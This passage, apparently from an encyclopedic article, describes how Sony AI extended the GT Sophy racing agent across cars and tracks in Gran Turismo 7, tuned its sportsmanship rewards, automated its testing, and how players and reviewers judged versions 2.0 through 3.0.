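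Custom Race then let players alter the cars. Seno told GTPlanet in *Gran Turismo Sophy 2.1* that, for version 2.1, the team added information about each car's tuning to the agent's observations. The team also made the training adaptive, so that it collected more data where the agent performed poorly, including with particular cars. Subramanian said that players could still build cars GT Sophy could not drive.

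Sophy seems to have been harder to extend to new tracks than to new cars. Kazunori Yamauchi, the creator of Gran Turismo and president of Polyphony Digital, said in late 2023 that the work on cars was nearly done and that tracks would come next. Updates then added one or two tracks at a time. That pace suggests that each track still needed its own training, or at least its own tests, but the developers have not confirmed this.

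### Keeping the larger field polite

The wider choice of cars also created more ways to collide, because a light hatchback and a fast racing car brake at different points and reach a corner at different speeds. GT Sophy had to handle a much wider range of behaviour on the track than in 2021, when everyone in a race drove the same model. The team therefore varied the training races, starting faster cars sometimes at the front and sometimes at the back.

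The researchers also struggled again to assign blame for collisions. Alisa Devlic told Sony AI that the more precisely they tried to define a collision, the more aggressive the agent became, as in 2021. The agent improved when the team changed the number of opponents and their starting positions, and adjusted the sportsmanship rewards for crowded situations.

Experts at Polyphony Digital again judged behaviour that the reward formula could not. Subramanian described a cycle in which they tried an agent and reported unacceptable behaviour, and the researchers worked out which part of the reward had most likely caused it, removed or modified that part, and trained again. He said the right level of aggression had been hard to find and the result was not perfect.

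### Testing before release

The 2021 agents had raced against four champions, but a released agent would race against anyone who owned the game. MacAlpine said that people often did things GT Sophy had never encountered in training, and that it could then effectively panic and veer off the road.

During testing, GT Sophy sometimes spun and crashed when four or more cars were in front of it, because this had rarely happened in training. With a deadline close, the team limited the number of cars in the agent's observations, which made a crowd look more like the situations it had trained on. The agent therefore cannot react to a car that its observations leave out, although the nearest cars usually matter most. The researchers also turned recorded failures into new training tasks, as they had at Sarthe in 2021.

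According to Fuchs, the team chose a policy by first removing any that collided too often or lapped too slowly. The team then applied the same kind of automatic filter as in 2021 and tested the remaining policies more thoroughly, including in races with every car the release would cover.

MacAlpine estimated that checking every car on every track by hand could have taken Polyphony Digital hundreds of hours. Version 2.0 had more than 3,000 combinations of car and track, so a five-minute test of each would take about 255 hours on one console. Sony AI automated the tests and ran them on over 1,000 consoles in parallel, which would cut the same job to about 20 minutes.

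In one test, GT Sophy started last and tried to pass as many built-in AI cars as possible. In another, it drove all 20 cars in a race where every car was the same model. For version 2.1, the team added cars with swapped engines, which Seno called an easy way to produce extreme cases. None of these tests included a human opponent, so people at Polyphony Digital also raced the candidates and gave their impressions.

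The policy had trouble driving the kart and the Tomahawk, an extremely fast fantasy car. The team excluded the cars that even its best policies could not drive reliably.

The agent also had to run on a PlayStation 5 while sharing its hardware with the graphics and the rest of the game. Seno said the team used Sony's own neural network software and optimised it further to make the policy run as fast as possible. Sony AI has not explained why the PlayStation 4 is excluded, but that console's weaker processor is a likely reason.

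### Where the built-in AI still drives

The built-in AI drives every computer-controlled car on the PlayStation 4. The Drive noted with some disappointment that it also still drove those cars in the PlayStation 5's single-player campaign when version 2.0 came out. Later free updates offered GT Sophy in Quick Race and Custom Race, so a player who works through the campaign's ordinary events can go a long time without racing against it.

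GT Sophy is also unavailable on many tracks in the free modes. PlayStation's *Gran Turismo 7* page lists 37 tracks with 110 layouts. GT Sophy was available on 22 tracks by July 2025, and Sony AI's history of the project, published a year later, lists no further additions to the free modes. On those figures, 15 tracks have no GT Sophy outside the Power Pack. If it supports one layout per track, as it did for the first 19, it covers a fifth of the layouts in these modes.

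Some tracks that GT Sophy races on in the Power Pack are missing from Custom Race. A player in GTPlanet's *GT7 June 2026 Update Discussion* named Daytona, Watkins Glen, Fuji and Autopolis, and asked for newer racing cars such as the Ferrari 296. The same player reported that a faulty save file put GT Sophy in cars it does not normally drive, including a Renault Twingo with a swapped engine. If that report is right, GT Sophy can at least get more cars moving than the game's approved list includes, which would make sense if Polyphony Digital approves a car only after testing.

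GT Sophy's dirt and snow races are available only in the Power Pack. It is less clear whether GT Sophy can race in rain. In January 2024, Subramanian named changing weather and long endurance races as skills it still had to learn. Version 3.0 can race for 24 hours, but neither the Power Pack page nor PlayStation.Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4* mentions rain.

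### Whether GT Sophy learns from players

Sony has published nothing that describes the released agent as learning while people play. Seno describes a finished network that runs on the console, and in 2024 Devlic said she hoped that players and the agent would continuously learn from each other in the future. Sony AI repeated her remark in July 2026.

The developers learned from players between versions. When Race Together launched, Sony AI (2023) said that feedback would shape later releases. GTPlanet's *What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* reports that the team spent the following months studying the data it had collected. Any change then had to go through training and testing before it reached the game.

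Because GT Sophy's policy is fixed, players who ram it repeatedly cannot teach it to ram back. But any manoeuvre that reliably makes it give way will keep working until Sony AI trains a new version and Polyphony Digital releases it.

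## How players received GT Sophy

Shortly before GT Sophy reached Gran Turismo 7, Peter Wurman told Digital Trends that he hoped players of every skill level would enjoy racing against it, feel challenged and become better drivers. Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, called the agent "competitive but polite". He said it would put pressure on players and try to overtake them, but leave them some space and not "divebomb" them. Divebombing means braking very late from well behind to force a way down the inside of a corner. Sony AI said that by version 2.1 the goal was an "achievable, fun racing experience" for beginners and advanced racers alike.

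Gran Turismo's built-in AI had set a low standard. The Drive's *Gran Turismo looks to bring superhuman AI racer to more cars* describes the series' traditional AI opponents as either hopelessly slow or artificially fast.

Sony appears to have published no figures on how many people race against GT Sophy, and there seems to be no survey or controlled study of what they think of it. The nearest thing is a poll in juanffy18's thread *Gran Turismo 7 “Power Pack” Paid DLC Now Available*, where 470 people guessed what the Power Pack would cost. The company's own summary comes from Wurman, who told GTPlanet in July 2023, without giving numbers, that many players had compared GT Sophy to their best online races against people, "but without the hassles", and that many wanted to be able to turn its skill down. Sony AI also cites a 2024 industry award, but this is publicity and doesn't show what players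 thought.

The rest of the evidence comes from reviews and from GTPlanet's forum, the main one for the series. People who write at length about computer-controlled drivers are probably keener and faster than the average player. Reviewers had little time with each version, and some first raced against it as Sony's guests. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Arrives in GT7 Update 1.29* (2023), written after a preview at PlayStation's North American headquarters, calls the new races the most fun its writer had ever had against a computer.

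### Room and contact in the first release

Adam Ismail, who rated himself very slightly above average, reviewed Race Together in Jalopnik's *New Gran Turismo 7 Update Brings Back Grand Valley*. He found that GT Sophy tended not to move more than once to defend its position, which fits the FIA's rule for the 2021 Olympic event. It usually left him just enough room to keep at least half of his car on the tarmac. The FIA's rules for that event require a full car's width, but Ismail still considered this clean driving.

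A much weaker driver wrote Gamer Matters' *How’s It Like Racing Against “Superhuman” AI in Gran Turismo 7*. After watching his replays, he concluded that he had caused most of the bumps by not leaving enough space. Sometimes he left a gap on the inside of a corner and closed it when GT Sophy went for it, and the agent's car spun. One player in Theufcveteran's thread *Your Experiences With GT Sophy* concluded that every contact was his own fault, because he habitually entered corners wide and then cut across.

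Other players in the thread disagreed. One said that GT Sophy kept ramming and divebombing him at higher difficulty levels, and that its driving showed skill "but no etiquette". Another complained of being hit from behind and was told that he must have braked far too early with GT Sophy right on his bumper. Early braking may well explain the collision, but stewards would normally still blame the car behind.

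The longest argument in Theufcveteran's thread was about a short clip from a player called Greycap. He was trying to pass on the inside, and GT Sophy turned into him twice in about five seconds. Greycap thought the agent either had not noticed him or did not care. His critics replied that he had plenty of unused room on the inside, and that GT Sophy had expected him to steer closer to the apex, the innermost point of the corner. Greycap pointed to the steering display, which showed him already turning in both times, for a slightly later apex.

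A player who took Greycap's side said that only Greycap's front wheel was alongside GT Sophy at the first contact, but his whole car was alongside at the second. An overlap up to the front wheel is probably a little less than a third of a car's length, so under the FIA's 2021 wording GT Sophy might have been entitled to turn in the first time. The second time, it had to leave him a car's width. One of Greycap's critics said it had left exactly that, so the two sides disagreed about how much room there was and whether Greycap had to use it.

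The 2021 reward formulas may partly explain such contact. On most tracks, if GT Sophy was slightly ahead when it turned in, it would have received only the fixed penalty for touching another car, not the larger one for hitting a car in front. Another possible reason is that its training opponents rarely took a late apex while passing on the inside. Both points are inferences, since Sony AI has not published the reward function or the training opponents for the 2023 release.

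Another player said the red GT Sophy car defended its place by force, cutting in front of him or bumping him to slow him down. He guessed that it had hit Greycap on purpose too. Wurman told GTPlanet that players often read intentions into the agent's behaviour when it was only reacting to the situation. He also said the team was examining "anomalous behaviors" that players had reported.

Players could beat GT Sophy by exploiting its restraint. Ismail could not keep up with it in an identical car at Tsukuba, a short track with several slow corners. He won only by blocking constantly and nearly stopping in those corners, which he said would have lost him a racing licence. Several forum members reported winning their one-on-one races by getting ahead at the start and defending to the finish.

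### A faster car instead of a slower opponent

One player in Theufcveteran's thread used an ordinary controller to try Race Together's three handicapped races and the one-on-one race once each at Tsukuba, with the following results.

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Beginner | Won by more than 8 seconds |
| Intermediate | Won by more than 3 seconds |
| Expert | Won by about a car's length |
| One-on-one, identical cars | Lost by 3 seconds |

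One player found the Expert race a lot of fun, so the handicap could produce a close contest. But another reported that the three levels at Tsukuba differed only in the player's tyres, and many players had hoped for an opponent whose skill they could adjust.

Players also complained about the starting order. Three slower GT Sophy cars started ahead of the player, well spread out, and one faster car started behind. Faster players passed the first three within a lap and never saw them again. They called this "chase the rabbit", their usual name for races against the built-in AI, in which the player starts far back and chases a distant leader. This format gave an agent trained for close racing little chance to show its skill, at least against a quick player.

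In the one-on-one races, some players found GT Sophy too precise to feel human. One objected that it could stay a tenth of a second behind him through braking, the corner and the exit. At 100 km/h that gap is less than three metres, and a person with a reaction time of a fifth of a second would often hit the car ahead. He preferred GT Sophy to the built-in AI "by miles" but wanted it to have slower reflexes. Wurman said that making an agent slower "in a real human way" had proved much harder than players assumed.

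### Versions 2.0 and 2.1: clean driving and artificial speed

In November 2023, early players of version 2.0 praised its racing etiquette more than its speed. A player who raced it at Spa on the hardest setting wrote in Theufcveteran's thread that it was always clean yet aggressive, and better than most people he met online. He was a little disappointed that it lifted off the throttle in bends the cars could take at full speed. In rlx's thread *Is Sophy 2.0 no longer competitive?*, another player said it no longer divebombed and he no longer had to block it to stay in front.

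Players also thought GT Sophy slowed down after the first lap. To check, rlx watched a replay of a race at Le Mans and recorded the leading car's top speed before four corners.

| Lap | First chicane (km/h) | Second chicane (km/h) | Mulsanne Corner (km/h) | Indianapolis (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 264 | 246 | 254 |
| 2 | 242 | 238 | 234 | 250 |
| 3 | 254 | 246 | 242 | 246 |

The leading car was a Mercedes-AMG for part of the race and a Ford for the rest, which could explain some of the difference, and rlx admitted that this was not enough data. In a second test in the thread, both drivers used a Bugatti Chiron. GT Sophy's reached 350 km/h before the first chicane with no other cars nearby, while a player's reached 360 km/h with its power cut to 70%. GT Sophy may have left the previous corner more slowly, but that seems unlikely to offset so much extra power.

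Two years later, one player explained the slowdown by saying that the game cuts the rivals' power after a lap if the human driver is far behind, and restores it once the human driver takes the lead. Players call this kind of adjustment rubber-banding. Polyphony Digital does not appear to have confirmed that version 2.0 does this. If the explanation is right, the game's power adjustment caused the slowdown, not GT Sophy's driving.

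In version 2.1, players could choose how much "boost" the rival cars received. One player in Magog's thread *Gran Turismo Sophy* ran ten-lap races at Suzuka in single-seaters with identical default settings. With boost on "weak", GT Sophy reached 300 km/h on the straights when it was behind, compared with about 285 for the player, and lapped in roughly 1 minute 34 seconds. With boost off, its best lap was about three seconds slower but still faster than the player's. Later in that race, its car could not reach 260 km/h at full throttle. Some players accepted artificial speed in exchange for a close race. Another player, in the *Gran Turismo 7 Custom Race thread*, liked GT Sophy but felt cheated out of his results and expected to stop playing.

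Players judged later versions against the 2023 preview. One player later timed GT Sophy at 2:11.265 around Suzuka in a Porsche Cayman. In a video from the preview, a YouTube driver had lapped the track in 2:07 in the same model, with GT Sophy close behind him for the whole lap. Four seconds is a large gap, although the comparison is rough because the laps come from different versions of the game.

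The same player complained that when all the cars were identical, the GT Sophy cars followed one another in a line without fighting for position. This is probably because copies of one policy drive identical cars at almost the same pace, so none can easily pass another.

Mixed grids could be much livelier. A player in 05XR8's *Gran Turismo 7 Custom Race thread* called a 15-minute race his best ever in the game. He spent the last five minutes swapping places with two GT Sophy cars, with some light contact but no foul driving, and won by less than a car's length. NASATTRACER, in *GT7 Sophy and A.I. custom Races*, ran vintage endurance races against both GT Sophy and the built-in AI, and found GT Sophy far smoother, without the built-in AI's sudden braking and random nudges.

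Version 2.1 still annoyed some players in close racing. One player in the *Gran Turismo 7 Custom Race thread* found that GT Sophy braked early, which made it easy to pass, but then divebombed him from a few car lengths back and forced him wide. He called this "really rather rude", though he said his own driving might be partly to blame. He also noticed that it never put a wheel over the white lines at Deep Forest, even though the game lets drivers go farther. This would fit the later reward function, which penalises the agent when even one tyre is off course, although no source makes the connection.

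### Version 3.0 and its first week

Reviewers of the Power Pack liked the harder racing. In GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC* (2025), Chaz Draycott found the rivals fast, aggressive and human-like, and finished second in his first two races. Damien O'Carroll, in *Game review* for a New Zealand motoring site, praised the cars for racing one another as well as the player, and approvingly called GT Sophy "vindictive" towards people who drive badly.

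On the forum, some players thought the rivals had unfair cars. One player qualified first for a race at Willow Springs with a lap of 1:19.3, ahead of a rival's 1:19.7. In the race, the rival caught him within half a lap and took a long right-hand bend at 185 km/h, while the player's car was at its limit at 175 km/h. Taking the same line at the higher speed requires about 12% more grip. The rival was just as fast on the straights, so the player could stay ahead only by blocking "a lot", as he wrote in Famine's thread *Surprise Gran Turismo 7 Update Brings Bugfixes and Power Pack Rebalancing*.

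A week after release, Polyphony Digital's *Update Details (1.66)* announced changes to the Power Pack's balance and the behaviour of its rival cars, without giving details. GTPlanet's *Surprise Gran Turismo 7 Update Brings Bugfixes and Power Pack Rebalancing* found that the Willow Springs rival had become easier to beat. Some players thought the change went too far. One had enjoyed having rivals close behind him and now lapped Trial Mountain four seconds faster than they did. Another thought one race had improved, but said GT Sophy still relied on "divebomb ramming" and much more powerful cars.

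In gtrotary's thread *GT7 Power Pack AI Too Easy?*, one player who won easily after spinning wanted harder races. Another player, who had a low online ranking, could barely manage some of the races at the easiest setting.

The most detailed complaint came from a player who drove the six-hour race at Suzuka and described it in wlashack's thread *Power Pack = sripted AI again*. Cars one or two laps behind him kept catching him and passing on the straights. They were under blue flags, which tell a driver about to be lapped to let the faster car through. He was quicker in the twisty sections, but they fought him there and sometimes pushed him off the track, until he began forcing them wide himself. His closest challenger made three pit stops in the last eight laps, which he took as a sign that the game was staging a close finish. He decided not to drive the other endurance races and called the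 pack a "waste of money".

The published 2021 reward had no term for blue flags, and its passing bonus made no exception for cars on different laps. An agent three laps down would have gained as much reward from repassing this player as from passing a rival for position. Sony has not published the reward for version 3.0, which may have the same gap. The gap would not explain the cars' speed on the straights, which might come from boost or from the way Polyphony Digital tuned them. Another player in the thread found that his rivals kept the same pace throughout, and that the leader did not slow down when the player was close behind in second place.

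### Missing modes and the price

Many complaints were about where people could race GT Sophy, not how it drove. Players told Wurman in 2023 that they wanted it throughout the campaign. Three years later, GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7’s Sophy AI Project Turns Five Years Old* still listed its absence from the campaign among the community's main frustrations, along with the slow addition of tracks. Players had also hoped for the return of B-Spec, a mode from earlier games in which the player directs a computer-controlled driver.

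One forum member suspected that Sony had kept GT Sophy off the PlayStation 4 to sell the newer console, because the agent had trained on PlayStation 4s. Those consoles had not run the agent's neural network, however. During the version 2.0 period, a player in the thread *What do you think about the singleplayer and the overall game design* complained that races against GT Sophy ended after three laps.

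The Power Pack offered much longer races, but players had to pay $29.99 for it and could not use their own cars. GTPlanet noted that some players thought better opponents should come with the game. O'Carroll, who tested the pack with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel, considered it a bargain with that equipment but "a bit of a stretch" with a television and a controller. In juanffy18's thread, one buyer liked racing GT Sophy but would not pay that price again, partly because he could not skip qualifying. Another, who called himself slow, spent 14 hours on 14 races on the first day, won seven and thought the pack made Gran Turismo 7 the best game in the series.
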